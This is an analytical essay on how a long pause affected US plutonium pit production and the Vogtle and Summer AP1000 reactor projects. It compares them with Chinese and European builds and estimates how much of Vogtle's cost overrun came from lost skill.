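At its peak, the Rocky Flats factory in Colorado could produce more than a thousand pits a year. In June 1989 federal agents raided it over suspected environmental crimes. Pit production stopped later that year and never resumed there.

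Pit production should have been easier to restart than making Fogbank because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Rocky Flats teams had documented every process in detail. Los Alamos had also kept working with plutonium throughout, so it had people who knew how the metal behaved.

Even so, Los Alamos did not make a pit that met the specifications until 2003. It then spent four years on experiments and calculations to show, without a nuclear test, that its pits would perform like those from Rocky Flats. From 2007 it made about thirty pits for the W88, another submarine warhead, but never more than eleven in a year. It finished the series in the early 2010s and stopped making pits.

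In 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in its plutonium building because of weaknesses in its precautions against accidental chain reactions. Some operations did not resume for more than three years. In October 2024 the NNSA accepted the first pit for the W87-1, the new land-based warhead. This was 35 years after Rocky Flats stopped production and more than a decade after the W88 series ended.

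Lost skill explains some of this. Los Alamos had good records but still could not start production quickly in the 1990s, and when it stopped after thirty pits, it lost much of the practice it had just gained. A shortage of specialists in preventing chain reactions also contributed to the 2013 shutdown. But the W87-1 needs a different pit from the W88, so its makers would have had to learn new things even if production had never stopped.

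The lack of a factory was probably the larger obstacle. Los Alamos makes pits in a building that opened in 1978 for research and has many other uses. In the mid-2000s Congress declined to fund a large new pit factory, and remembered skill could not have replaced it. Since April 2024 staff have worked in the building around the clock, in two day shifts and two night shifts. The main reason, according to a laboratory fact sheet cited by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local organization critical of the laboratory, is that workers need time to install new equipment while their colleagues make pits in the same building.

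Congress requires the NNSA to be able to produce 80 pits a year by 2030. The NNSA planned for Los Alamos to make at least 30 and for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to make 50. Savannah River has never made pits, so its workers are learning how, in a building that contractors started for another purpose and never finished. In 2021, the NNSA admitted that it would miss the 2030 date. That year, it expected the Savannah River plant to cost up to $11 billion, and later estimates have reached about $25 billion.

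Los Alamos plans to spend $11.5 billion on pit production over five years, according to an April 2026 count by Nuclear Watch New Mexico. If it made 30 pits a year, each would cost about $77 million. Much of the money is for equipment that should last for decades, so the figure does not measure the long-run cost of a pit. Actual output is probably well below 30 a year, and the NNSA does not appear to have published how many pits Los Alamos has completed since the first.

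In 2026 the government tried to speed up pit production. In April, 404 Media reported that President Trump wanted to double it (listed in Thomas, 2026, *AM Nukes Roundup*). Project Velocity is meant to speed up work at Los Alamos, according to a September editorial in the *Santa Fe New Mexican* posted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The NNSA also published a draft study of the environmental effects of expanding production. Local campaigners objected to more plutonium work at Livermore, according to Strzemp (2026), *Environmental group opposes increased plutonium research at LLNL*.

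It is disputed whether the United States needs new pits so soon. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) describes a recent study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. The study found that the plutonium in American weapons is ageing slowly and has not aged enough to cast doubt on how the weapons would perform today. Spaulding and Asplund conclude that the NNSA is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that does not exist. But the study covers only ageing, and a government that wants more warheads or new types may need new pits anyway.

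The NNSA at first withheld the unclassified summary of the JASON study. In August 2026, Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued for the release of another study, on pit production at both sites (Horwath 2026, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*). Because so little has been published, outsiders can list the causes of the delay but cannot say how many years each one added.

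Durable old pits have given the NNSA decades to recover, and stored material also gave it time to resume making a special alloy used in warheads. Y-12 did not make the alloy for twenty years, and the factories used a limited supply from earlier production. In November 2026 the NNSA approved Y-12 to make it again, after experts from Livermore and Los Alamos had examined the process and the finished material, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). The announcement gives neither the cost of the restart nor the reason production had stopped. With a reserve like this, a restarted plant can fail a few times before the supply runs out, but managers can also delay the restart while the people who remember the work retire.

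## Vogtle and Summer: building again after the gap, 2006 to 2024

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission first certified the AP1000 design in 2006. American utilities intended to build fourteen AP1000s, according to Don Grace, an engineer who monitored Vogtle for the state of Georgia, in Power Magazine's *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors?* The utilities finished two, Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle, where Georgia Power already had two reactors from the 1980s. In 2009 the company and its partners expected to pay about $14 billion and finish in 2017. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in 2024. The final cost was $36.8 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*.

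### Fifteen years at Vogtle

State regulators approved the project in March 2009, and Georgia Power started work that year without a completed design (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2023). Experts on the regulators' staff reviewed the company's first progress report, from August 2009, and testified that it gave a distorted picture of the costs and that the company was already late with its permits. Federal regulators issued the licence in 2012, and workers poured the first nuclear concrete in 2013.

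Westinghouse and an engineering firm, the Shaw Group, had agreed to design and build the reactors at a largely fixed price. Another engineering firm, CB&I, bought Shaw and then sold the nuclear construction business to Westinghouse in 2015. Westinghouse hired a fourth company, Fluor, to manage the workforce. Westinghouse could not absorb the cost overruns and filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, then took charge of Vogtle and hired Bechtel as the main builder. The new managers raised the budget to about $26 billion. The final cost was about $32 billion, according to the September 2024 update of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*.

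The published totals differ because they count different things. The department estimated its $32 billion by scaling up the costs of Georgia Power's 45.7% share, which is inexact because the partners had different financing costs. *America's nuclear power revival arrives* (Amy, 2023) reported an Associated Press calculation that the owners would pay $31 billion. Adding the $3.7 billion that Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, paid the owners to escape the fixed-price guarantee brings the total to nearly $35 billion. Toshiba's money belongs in the cost because it built part of the plant. All these totals include interest, which kept growing as the project fell behind.

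### The abandoned twin in South Carolina

South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper hired the same contractors as Vogtle's owners to build two reactors of the same design at V.C. Summer. In 2015 their lawyers asked Bechtel for an independent assessment, and its team spent more than five weeks on the site. In its *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016), Bechtel told the owners that the design was unfinished, the schedule did not reflect conditions on the site, and morale was low.

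Summer's owners abandoned both reactors in 2017, a few months after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. The reactors were about one-third complete, according to ConstructConnect. Bechtel's report on the project later became public, though the South Carolina utilities had told state officials they had no copy to share, Utility Dive reported. Georgia's regulators also had to decide in 2017 whether to abandon Vogtle, and they voted to continue.

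South Carolina Electric & Gas said that Bechtel had found nothing new and accused it of seeking a long consulting contract, which Bechtel denied, according to Construction Dive. Bechtel did stand to gain from unflattering findings about its competitors. But Georgia's monitors, who had no contract to win, described much the same problems at Vogtle.

The two projects are not independent tests of American builders, because they shared a design, a main contractor and a module factory. A flaw in any of these would have damaged both.

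### Building from unfinished drawings

Vogtle used a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation and depends on a detailed design. Under the older system, a utility got a construction permit first and could settle many details before applying to operate the plant. The combined licence saves time if the design is finished, but otherwise the builder has to ask permission to change licensed details while crews wait.

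In an MIT thesis, *Capital cost evaluation of advanced reactor designs under uncertainty and risk*, Stewart (2022) counted 188 licence amendments and exemptions for Unit 3. Fifty changed the plant's structure, including the spacing of reinforcing bars and the layout of buildings. Another 55 changed equipment and 17 changed electrical systems. The other 66 were miscellaneous, and some only altered emergency planning or operating procedures, so the total overstates how often the drawings changed.

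More than two years into construction at Summer, Bechtel found more than 1,000 "drawing holds", which stop work on part of a drawing until the designer settles an open question. Even the drawings Westinghouse had issued often showed things crews could not build, which led to further changes and delays.

Stewart says the companies started early because a federal loan-guarantee programme was about to expire and because they wanted to be first in the nuclear revival they expected. These were bad incentives, and an unfamiliar design made them more costly. But they are poor evidence of lost expertise, because American builders had also changed designs during construction in the 1970s and 1980s, when they had plenty of recent practice.

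Lost skill is a better explanation for the drawings that nobody could build. The Energy Department lists too little "constructability review" among the root causes at Vogtle. In such a review, experienced builders check a drawing before the designer issues it, to see whether a crew could reach a pipe or fit a part. In 2009, few engineers had recently built a reactor and could have spotted these problems. But nobody had built an AP1000 before the Chinese projects that began at about the same time, so even experienced reviewers would have missed some of the problems.

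### Late modules from Louisiana

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 so that a factory could make large sections and ship them to the site for quick assembly. Shaw made the structural modules in Louisiana. According to Stewart, it delivered 100 of the 146 modules for Summer on time and the other 46 between six and eighteen months late.

A few late parts could stop a lot of work. One module, the steel formwork for the steam generator cavity, consisted of 47 smaller pieces. A crane had to lower it into the steel containment vessel, but could lift it over only one of the vessel's rings. Crews therefore couldn't add the second ring until the module was in place, and a delay in any of the 47 pieces could hold them up.

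William Jacobs, the state's independent construction monitor, reported in 2012 that Shaw lacked the experience to manufacture nuclear components successfully. The Energy Department found that fabricators had started work from incomplete designs that later changed, and that some modules could not realistically be built as drawn. Others could not leave the factory because their quality paperwork was missing. The site's managers eventually had modules shipped unfinished, which moved work the factory was supposed to do back to the construction site.

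The missing paperwork probably reflects lost skill, since many American suppliers had given up their nuclear quality certificates when orders stopped. But much of the trouble came from changing drawings and a new product. Nobody in the country had made AP1000 modules before, so Shaw's workers could not have forgotten how.

Shaw also had bad luck. Natural gas became cheap, forecasts of electricity demand fell, and utilities cancelled most of the orders that the module business needed. A factory that expects to supply fourteen reactors can learn on the first two and use what it learned on the other twelve. With fewer orders, Shaw had less reason to invest in improving its work.

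### Defective work

In 2009, half the engineered backfill, the compacted soil that supports the buildings, failed to meet regulatory standards, which delayed the project by six months before it had its federal licence. In 2012, workers incorrectly installed reinforcing bars in the basemat, the concrete slab under the reactor. Stewart attributes such errors to a workforce that lacked experience with nuclear construction and its rules.

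The problems with the backfill are among the clearest evidence of lost skill at Vogtle, because placing soil had nothing to do with the AP1000's new design and American contractors had done it under dozens of reactors. The problems with the reinforcing bars are more ambiguous evidence, since licence amendments kept changing details of the same kind.

Rework remained a major source of delay for years. At different times, 40% to 80% of the components workers tested failed, according to the Energy Department. In 2021, inspectors were still finding cables too close together, which violated a standard meant to stop one fault from disabling backup systems. Monitors also told regulators about faulty pipe supports in an emergency system, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Georgia Power said the supports were not a safety concern, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed.

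Unit 3 also did badly in hot functional testing, in which operators heat the cooling system to its working temperature without nuclear fuel and run almost the whole plant together. The testing took 94 days instead of the 45 Southern Nuclear had allowed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Grace judged the reactor to be in worse condition than earlier American plants at the same stage.

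Grace had decades of nuclear experience, so this is a rare direct comparison with work done before the gap. But Southern Nuclear had postponed a lot of construction until after the tests, and testing a plant before it is ready makes it look worse, however skilled its builders are.

### Workers who waited and workers who left

Between August and October 2016, a consultant spent five weeks studying how Vogtle's workers used their time, according to ENR's *Plan to Accelerate Georgia Nuclear Power Project Failed Badly*. A follow-up visit in early 2017 found some improvement, but workers still often stood idle, started late or left early.

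Idle workers may still be skilled, and crews also wasted most of their scheduled hours before the gap. At Summer, Bechtel blamed low productivity on bad designs, long periods of overtime, complicated work packages (the written instructions for each job) and an ageing workforce, according to RT Specialty's *Secret Bechtel Report Details ‘Significant’ Problems at V.C. Summer Nuclear Project*. Only the ageing workforce has an obvious link to the gap, and the other causes are mostly management problems.

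The Energy Department did find, however, that a shortage of nuclear workers in key trades forced contractors to hire inexperienced people, who took longer over each task even before any rework. People in the industry also told the department that federal rules for nuclear sites may have limited training on the job. Productivity improved after Southern Nuclear took over, but about eighteen months later the state's staff still reported too few craft workers, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

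New workers did not always stay long enough to use what they had learned. Half the electricians left between Unit 3 and Unit 4. This organizational forgetting happened without a hiatus in construction, and better pay or conditions might have prevented some of it.

### The people in charge

Westinghouse knew how to design reactors, but after 2015 it was also responsible for building them and managing the whole project. The Energy Department concluded that these three jobs needed different expertise. The site was already in trouble when Westinghouse took it over. In the following months the workforce grew, but the project fell further behind, according to ENR.

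The contractors also worked for years without a fully integrated, "resource-loaded" schedule, which shows the workers and materials each task needs. Without one, a manager can assign the same crew to two places and not discover the conflict until the day of the work. The owners were poorly equipped to notice such problems. Bechtel advised Summer's owners to hire more people with experience in engineering, purchasing and construction so that they could spot problems as they arose.

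The Office of Technology Assessment had warned of this weakness in management in 1984. The weakness is good evidence of lost skill, but the skill had not disappeared from the country. Jacobs had helped build and start up seven nuclear plants, and Bechtel's reviewers had more than 300 years of combined experience on nuclear projects. Such people were available in 2009, but the owners and contractors did not put enough of them in charge.

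The project's forecasts were still too optimistic after its managers were replaced. In December 2020, Southern Nuclear expected to start hot functional testing in about five weeks, but it took eighteen. Roetger and Jacobs (2021), in *Public Disclosure Direct Testimony of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr*, examined the company's next forecast, that it would load fuel 69 days after the tests. On 20 May 2021, 517 test activities remained, and the company still had to hand 85 systems over to the plant's operators. Federal regulators would need 17 of the 69 days for their review. The company expected Unit 3 to enter service in January 2022, but the unit did so eighteen months later.

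Inexperience explains this less well than it explains the mistakes of 2009, because people had been working on Vogtle for more than a decade. Incentives probably mattered more. In June 2020, monitors had testified that the focus on big milestones was delaying other critical work, according to ENR's *Monitoring Groups Question Schedule of Plant Vogtle Nuclear Project*. A manager who has promised investors and regulators a test date can meet it by postponing work that the test does not require.

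### Fixed prices and arguments over who pays

A fixed price protects the buyer if both sides know what the builder has to build. At Vogtle they did not know this fully, so each design change could start an argument about who should pay for it. NC WARN's *Electric customers beware* (2011) reported that by December 2011, before the project had its federal licence, the companies were already disputing the cost of many changes. NC WARN opposed the project, but the disputes were real and had reached the courts by 2012.

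Bechtel found that the contract at Summer served neither the owners nor the builders particularly well. Westinghouse and CB&I were on bad terms, largely for commercial reasons, which gave them reason to protect their claims against each other instead of solving problems quickly. Westinghouse's bankruptcy was the most expensive result, since it forced Vogtle's owners to reorganize their project halfway through.

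Georgia Power also had weak incentives to control costs. Regulators and state lawmakers let it charge customers for financing costs during construction and pass on much of the overrun. The regulators' staff estimated that the company could earn an extra $9.4 billion in profit over 60 years if it were allowed to charge for everything it spent. However, its parent, Southern Company, had written off $3.26 billion by May 2023.

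This is mainly evidence of bad incentives. Experienced utilities might have bargained better, but manufacturers also sold complete reactors at fixed prices in the 1960s, so both sides could choose this kind of contract without a thirty-year gap in construction.

### New rules and the pandemic

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators reconsidered what would happen if an airliner hit a reactor. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess such a crash and show that the fuel would stay cool or the containment would stay intact. Westinghouse redesigned the AP1000's shield building, the thick outer structure around the steel containment, using steel panels filled with concrete. The commission did not approve the amended design until December 2011.

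The delay continued on site. A January 2015 deposition, quoted by Stewart, listed slow installation of the shield building panels among the problems that might determine the finish date. The rule therefore made a new design harder to finish and build, which has little to do with lost skill. It is hard to say how much time the rule added. In November 2011 Georgia Power reported a five-month delay from design approval and licensing together, but that figure excludes the later trouble with the panels.

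The pandemic was bad luck, but it came too late to explain most of Vogtle's overrun. According to the Energy Department's figures, the expected cost had already risen by about $12 billion by 2017, two-thirds of the eventual $18 billion increase. The project was also more than four years late before the pandemic began. Vogtle had recorded about 2,800 positive tests by December 2021, and absences disrupted every part of the work.

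### Stewart's simulation of the delay

Stewart built a computer model of 226 construction activities to estimate how much delay each of three kinds of random setback would cause. He ran it 1,000 times for each of eight reactor designs.

- **Change orders** are alterations to the design after work has been planned. Stewart set their frequency from Vogtle's licence amendments. Crews had to redo whatever they had finished and also worked less efficiently, a penalty he took from a 1987 study of construction projects.
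- **Human error** could strike any activity. He derived its probability from a study of very large projects, in which new technology had lengthened schedules by 23% on average. For a plant resembling the AP1000, each task on the first unit had a 38% chance of an error.
- **Supply chain delays** affected only components without an established supplier. Each had a one-in-three chance of arriving late, by twelve months on average, roughly as the modules at Summer had.

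In a simulation of eight designs, change orders explained 73% of the delay to first-of-a-kind plants, human error 23% and late supplies 4%. This supports the view that an unfinished design caused most of the problems, but the percentages do not measure what happened at Vogtle. They also depend on separating causes that overlapped in practice. Some modules were late because their drawings had changed, and some drawings changed because an inexperienced designer had made a mistake.

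The model also seems to omit some causes of delay. For the plant most like the AP1000, the typical simulated delay was a little over two years, and only one run in forty exceeded five to six years. Vogtle's Unit 3 was about seven years late. Stewart did not model the bankruptcy, the pandemic or managers who kept misjudging their own progress.

### Who blames the gap

The U.S. Department of Energy's *5 Ways the U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Is Evolving in 2024* (2024) blames an incomplete design, an immature supply chain and an untrained workforce. The department's longer analysis estimates how much these problems cost. It starts from an overnight cost of about $15,000 per kilowatt, in 2024 dollars, and separates what Vogtle cost from what the next pair of AP1000s should cost.

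| Part of Vogtle's overnight cost | Dollars per kilowatt |
| --- | --- |
| Training a workforce new to nuclear construction | 1,500 |
| Immature supply chain and purchasing | 700 |
| Being at the start of the learning curve | 700 |
| Licensing an incomplete design | 1,600 |
| Starting construction without complete drawings and work packages | 1,000 |
| Changing the main contractor | 500 |
| Other inefficiencies at Vogtle | 700 |
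| Expected cost of the next pair | 8,300 |

The "other" row is the department's $3,800 subtotal for inefficiencies at Vogtle minus the three items it lists. The workforce and the supply chain together account for $2,200, and the unfinished design for $2,600. The department was trying to persuade utilities to order more AP1000s, so it had a reason to classify costs as one-time. This makes the $8,300 figure more doubtful than the comparison between causes.

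The department also named seven root causes, including the shortage of experienced workers, and judged that project leaders could mostly have controlled all of them except the pandemic. In the department's view, then, the gap made the job harder, but managers who recognized the problem could have trained people earlier and more thoroughly.

Jacopo Buongiorno, a nuclear engineer at MIT, blamed the gap more directly, telling a panel covered by S&P Global (2024) that the industry had built nothing for three decades and "when they decided to restart, they were already behind". He also blamed low initial estimates and the habit of starting construction with incomplete designs. Jennifer Granholm, then energy secretary, said that trouble with the workforce and construction was unsurprising after so long without a new plant.

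In Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*, Chris Womack, Southern Company's chief executive, likewise said that building the first new reactors in more than 30 years had made a complex job harder. Womack had the most to gain from this explanation because regulators were about to decide how much of the overrun customers should pay. A company can more easily defend costs caused by a national loss of skill than costs caused by its own decisions. Tom Newsome, the regulators' director of utility finance, blamed "management's continuous, poor judgment".

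Grace mentioned limited nuclear labour and expertise, but gave more attention to the disappearance of orders and to a design he considered inherently expensive. If he is right about the design, the plant would have been expensive even with skilled builders and finished drawings. Part of the overrun would then reflect an original estimate, $14 billion, that was too low, as Buongiorno also suspected.

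The argument against blaming the gap is that a finished design and a sound contract would have prevented most of the overrun. This is persuasive for the years before 2017. Unfinished drawings delayed the modules, left crews idle and caused disputes between the companies, and under the fixed-price contract those disputes led to a bankruptcy.

It explains the later years less well. By 2021, much more of the design was complete, the fixed-price contract was gone, and Bechtel, which had diagnosed the problems at Summer, was the main builder. Yet inspectors were still finding defects, and managers were missing deadlines only a few weeks away. Some of those defects may date from before 2017, when Southern Nuclear took over years of other companies' work, but there seems to be no public count of how many.

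## How much of the overrun lost skill explains

The causes of Vogtle's overrun overlap too much to separate by looking only at Vogtle, but China built its first AP1000s over many of the same years, with an industry that had never stopped building reactors. Problems that both countries had probably came from the design. The pause in American reactor construction can explain at most what remains of the overrun after also allowing for differences in wages, regulation and finance.

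A second comparison is the EPR, a larger reactor that French and German companies designed together. Builders in Finland and France started work on it after a long gap in reactor construction, while builders in China had no such gap.

The AP1000 dates in the table come from *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Idaho National Laboratory. Most of the EPR figures come from *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), Jean-Martin Folz's report on the French project for its owner, the utility EDF. Neither European reactor was running when Folz reported, so the start dates are more recent. Olkiluoto in Finland began regular production in April 2023, and Flamanville first produced power in December 2024.

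| Reactors | Recent practice | Planned time from first concrete | Actual time | Cost compared with first estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP1000: Sanmen 1 and 2, China | Yes | About 4.5 years | 9.4 and 8.9 years | 1.5 times |
| AP1000: Haiyang 1 and 2, China | Yes | About 5 years | 9.1 and 8.6 years | Not published |
| AP1000: Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | No | About 4 years | 10.3 and 10.4 years | 2.6 times |
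| EPR: Taishan 1 and 2, China | Yes | 4.3 years | 9.2 and 9.4 years | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| EPR: Olkiluoto 3, Finland | No | 4 years | About 17.5 years | Not given |
| EPR: Flamanville 3, France | No | 4.5 years | About 17 years | More than 3 times, by 2019 |

### The AP1000 in China

The new AP1000 design probably caused a large part of Vogtle's delay, since a Chinese workforce with plenty of recent practice ran into much of the same trouble building it. Chinese crews poured the first nuclear concrete at Sanmen in April 2009, four years before work reached that stage at Vogtle. Each of China's first four AP1000s took about nine years, roughly twice as long as planned. Designers revised the plant during construction, safety standards changed after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and suppliers had to redesign and retest the main coolant pumps. Managers also found it hard to coordinate the prefabricated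 modules.

On average, Vogtle's reactors took about 16 months longer than the Chinese ones. Spangler and colleagues attribute 13 to 16 months of Vogtle's delay to Westinghouse's bankruptcy and the pandemic, which would explain nearly all the difference. *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000*, an MIT study (Shirvan 2024), reports that productivity on most tasks was of the same order in the United States and China.

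Vogtle probably compares worse with the Chinese projects than the similar construction times suggest. Those times start at the first nuclear concrete, so they leave out the failed backfill and other early mistakes. The Americans also started later and could have learned from China's problems. The overrun also helped cause the bankruptcy, which more skilled builders might have avoided. However, the first Chinese reactors kept the original design, without the changes that American regulators required to protect against aircraft crashes.

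Costs differed much more than construction times. Sanmen's owners expected to pay 32.4 billion yuan for two reactors but paid about 50 billion ($7.3 billion), roughly a fifth of Vogtle's cost. That was a 54% overrun, partly caused by changes to import taxes. Vogtle's overrun was about 160%, assuming a final cost of $36.8 billion.

China's second series shows how much of the early trouble came from building an unfamiliar design. In June 2022, crews at Sanmen started building the first CAP1000, a version of the AP1000 with more Chinese-made parts. Eight more were under construction by April 2025. Spangler and colleagues compared how long the two series took to reach the same points in construction.

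| Days from first nuclear concrete until crews had installed | First series | Second series | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main auxiliary building module | 143 | 74 | 48% |
| The steam generator module | 314 | 197 | 37% |
| The water tank module inside the containment | 684 | 346 | 50% |
| The reactor vessel | 1,249 | 547 | 56% |
| The top of the containment vessel | 1,641 | 797 | 51% |

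Chinese builders therefore halved the time on their second attempt, although they were already experienced at building reactors before their first. Changes to the design and its supply chain explain part of the improvement. No CAP1000 was finished when Spangler and colleagues wrote, and the worst delays in the first series had come late. However, the CAP1400, a larger relative of the design, reached the grid in 1,961 days, 39% faster than the average for the first four AP1000s.

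The costs of the second series are less certain. The figure of $5.6 billion for two reactors at Lianjiang is an estimate from before construction, and the equivalent estimate for Sanmen was too low by a third. Spangler and colleagues nevertheless treat the Lianjiang figure as confirmation that repetition makes the design cheap.

China also had a gap between June 2010 and June 2022, when it started no reactors of the AP1000 family except the two CAP1400s. Yet the second series went much faster, probably because Chinese companies built other reactors during the gap and had passed on what they learned from the first four. A pause in building one design seems to do little harm if the people and suppliers stay in the industry.

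### The EPR in Europe and China

The EPR comparison looks worse for the countries with a gap. The two reactors at Taishan in China each took a little over nine years to build, while Olkiluoto and Flamanville each took about seventeen. Together, the Taishan reactors cost the equivalent of €12.35 billion, according to Folz, almost exactly what EDF then expected the one at Flamanville to cost.

French builders were already slow before their gap. The reactor Chooz B1, begun in 1984, took 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading. EDF had too many power stations then and was in no hurry, but Civaux 2, the last reactor before the gap, still took 98 months. Taishan's reactors took 102 and 108 months. EDF's plan to complete Flamanville in 54 months was therefore never realistic, and Folz called the initial estimates unrealistic "at best". A practised French industry might have needed eight to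 twelve years to reach fuel loading. Flamanville took more than sixteen, so lost skill and all other causes together would account for a difference of roughly four to eight years.

Work began on Flamanville 24 years after it began on Chooz B1 and 16 years after it began on Civaux 2. Folz found that most of the companies involved had lost skill, even though they had kept maintaining and inspecting existing reactors, as their American counterparts had.

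The welds are the best evidence that lost skill contributed to the overrun. Inspectors passed the welds on the brackets for the reactor building's main crane, but those welds turned out to have numerous defects. A new company had to make replacement brackets, which set the work back more than a year. In 2010 the reactor's manufacturer, Areva, found defects in 80% of the welds that attached fittings to the reactor lid, and it did not finish the repairs until 2015. In 2017 EDF announced that welds on the main steam system fell short of the required quality. It later proposed waiting until after the reactor had started to repair eight of the hardest-to-reach welds, but the regulator refused. In 2019 EDF postponed fuel loading by three years.

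Welding is an old craft, so the new design does not easily explain such failures. In the Sénat's *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, members of the French parliament's technology office attributed the defects partly to a loss of industrial skill. A summary of Folz's findings published by the Assemblée nationale also singled out welders. World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry* reports that Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, gave EDF a month to plan how to deal with problems such as skills shortages.

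But even the problems with the welds can't be put down to lost skill alone. The steam pipes had to meet an exceptionally strict standard because the safety case assumed they would never break. The rules for pressure equipment also changed in 2005, and the authorities and manufacturers spent years working out what the new rules meant.

Folz discusses eight causes besides lost skill, and several were management failures. EDF did not appoint a full-time project director until 2015. It had barely begun the detailed engineering when it committed to the project, and later made about 4,500 design changes. The expected engineering work grew from 5 million hours to about 22 million. Flamanville's team also learned little from Olkiluoto, which had started two years earlier, because EDF and Areva were rivals as well as partners.

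EDF divided the overrun into four categories, using the cost estimate that stood until July 2018. Folz gives the figures separately for contracts and engineering. With the two combined, EDF attributed about a third of the overrun to extra materials and work it had failed to anticipate, 14% to regulation, 22% to delay, and 31% to mishaps and first-of-a-kind problems. Lost skill is not a separate category. If its effects fall mainly under delay and mishaps, it could explain at most about half of the overrun, and those categories also include the effects of bad management and an unfamiliar design. Later cost increases also came mostly from delay and mishaps, so the limit may be somewhat higher for the finished reactor.

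### Wages, regulation and finance

Lower wages are one reason Chinese reactors cost less, but not the main one. *Managing Drivers of Cost in the Construction of Nuclear Plants* (Ingersoll, Gogan and Locatelli, 2020) compared expensive Western projects with cheaper ones elsewhere, mostly in Asia, applying the same 7% interest rate to all of them. It found that labour was not the largest part of the difference, much of which came from interest, which accumulates during delays, and from indirect services such as design, supervision and project management.

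They also found that the best American plants of the past cost about as much as the cheaper foreign plants do now, so American wages and regulation don't by themselves make reactors unaffordable. But the expensive projects in the sample were all first-of-a-kind plants built after decades of inactivity, while most of the cheap ones were repeats. The sample therefore can't be used to separate the effect of the inactivity from the effect of a new design. Sanmen makes it possible to separate them, because an experienced industry was building a new design there for the first time.

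Comparing overruns as percentages removes some of the effect of wages, since each country's first estimate already reflected local wages. If Vogtle had exceeded its $14 billion estimate by 54%, as Sanmen did, it would have cost about $21.6 billion. INL's *Literature Review of Adv Reactor Cost Estimates* (2024) puts the typical cost multiplier for a first-of-a-kind reactor at 1.6, within a range of 1.3 to 2.1. If the owners' estimate left out this extra cost, a typical first attempt would have cost a similar amount, $22.4 billion.

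An industry with no gap in construction might therefore have overspent by around $8 billion on the same design. Vogtle's actual overrun was close to $23 billion, so the other $15 billion or so would be due to everything that went worse there than at Sanmen.

Part of the remaining $15 billion clearly has other causes. Spangler and colleagues attribute about $590 per kilowatt to the bankruptcy and the pandemic, or $1.3 billion for the whole plant. Shirvan estimates that being the first project to complete the combined licensing process cost $1,600 per kilowatt, or about $3.5 billion. Subtracting both leaves around $10 billion, slightly less than half of the overrun. That $10 billion still includes the cost of the aircraft rule, which nobody seems to have published separately, and some of the extra interest. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial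 Liftoff* (2024), Vogtle's financing costs rose from about $4 billion to $8 billion.

Comparing Vogtle with older American plants avoids the differences between countries. Spangler and colleagues found that the better historical projects had an average overnight cost of $5,830 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars. In 1987, a typical project cost 74% more than a good one, which suggests about $10,100 per kilowatt for a typical older plant. Vogtle cost about $15,000 per kilowatt. The gap between Vogtle and the typical older plant is a third of Vogtle's cost, or roughly $12 billion of the $36.8 billion.

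That difference also includes the cost of a new design, newer safety rules and the bankruptcy, so lost skill should account for only part of it. But the difference is not a strict upper limit, because the AP1000 needs less material and fewer components than older reactors, and a practised industry might have built it for less than a typical 1987 plant. Both limits, which come from quite different evidence, suggest that the gap caused no more than about half of the overrun.

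Shirvan also estimated the effect of inexperience directly, and the Energy Department used his figures in its breakdown of Vogtle's cost. The breakdown attributes $1,500 per kilowatt to inexperienced workers and $700 to an immature supply chain, which together make up 15% of the overnight cost. If financing costs rose in proportion, these two factors explain about $5.4 billion, or almost a quarter of the overrun.

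These figures include only what the next project could save. Shirvan found that Vogtle's original contractors spent an extra $4,000 per kilowatt on construction services, which includes the $1,500. Inexperience probably caused some of the other $2,500 too, but Shirvan expects at least part of it to recur because the next project will have different contractors and many new workers.

### What one repetition recovered

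If lost skill raised costs, practice should have lowered them again. The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that Unit 4 was about 20% cheaper to build than Unit 3 and that the work was about 30% more efficient. Spangler and colleagues put the saving at 15% to 20%.

The clearest improvement was in testing. Unit 3 took 783 days to go from the cold pressure test of its pipes to the point when operators began heating the fuelled reactor, while Unit 4 took 288. Hot functional testing took 42 days on Unit 4, less than half as long as on Unit 3. The largest saving was in the time between the end of that testing and the regulator's finding that the plant met its licence, which fell from 371 days to 88. Unit 3's builders had left more work until after the tests, so Unit 4's team had a better-prepared plant as well as more practice.

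Spangler and colleagues found no consistent improvement across all of construction. Unit 4 usually reached each milestone about a year after Unit 3, because the same workers had to finish a task on Unit 3 before starting it on Unit 4. The milestone dates do not show hours worked, so a crew could have become much more efficient without reaching the next milestone sooner.

If Unit 4 cost 20% less than Unit 3, and the two together cost $36.8 billion, then Unit 3 cost about $20.4 billion and Unit 4 about $16.4 billion. By this rough calculation, one repetition saved about $4 billion, compared with an overrun of nearly $23 billion. If Unit 4 cost only 15% less, the saving would be about $3 billion.

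This calculation is only a rough guide because it assigns interest to one unit or the other. The owners borrowed for the whole project, and interest built up on both units while they waited for Unit 3. A 20% saving would be worth about $2.3 billion if applied only to the roughly $21 billion that the department counts as engineering, purchasing and construction.

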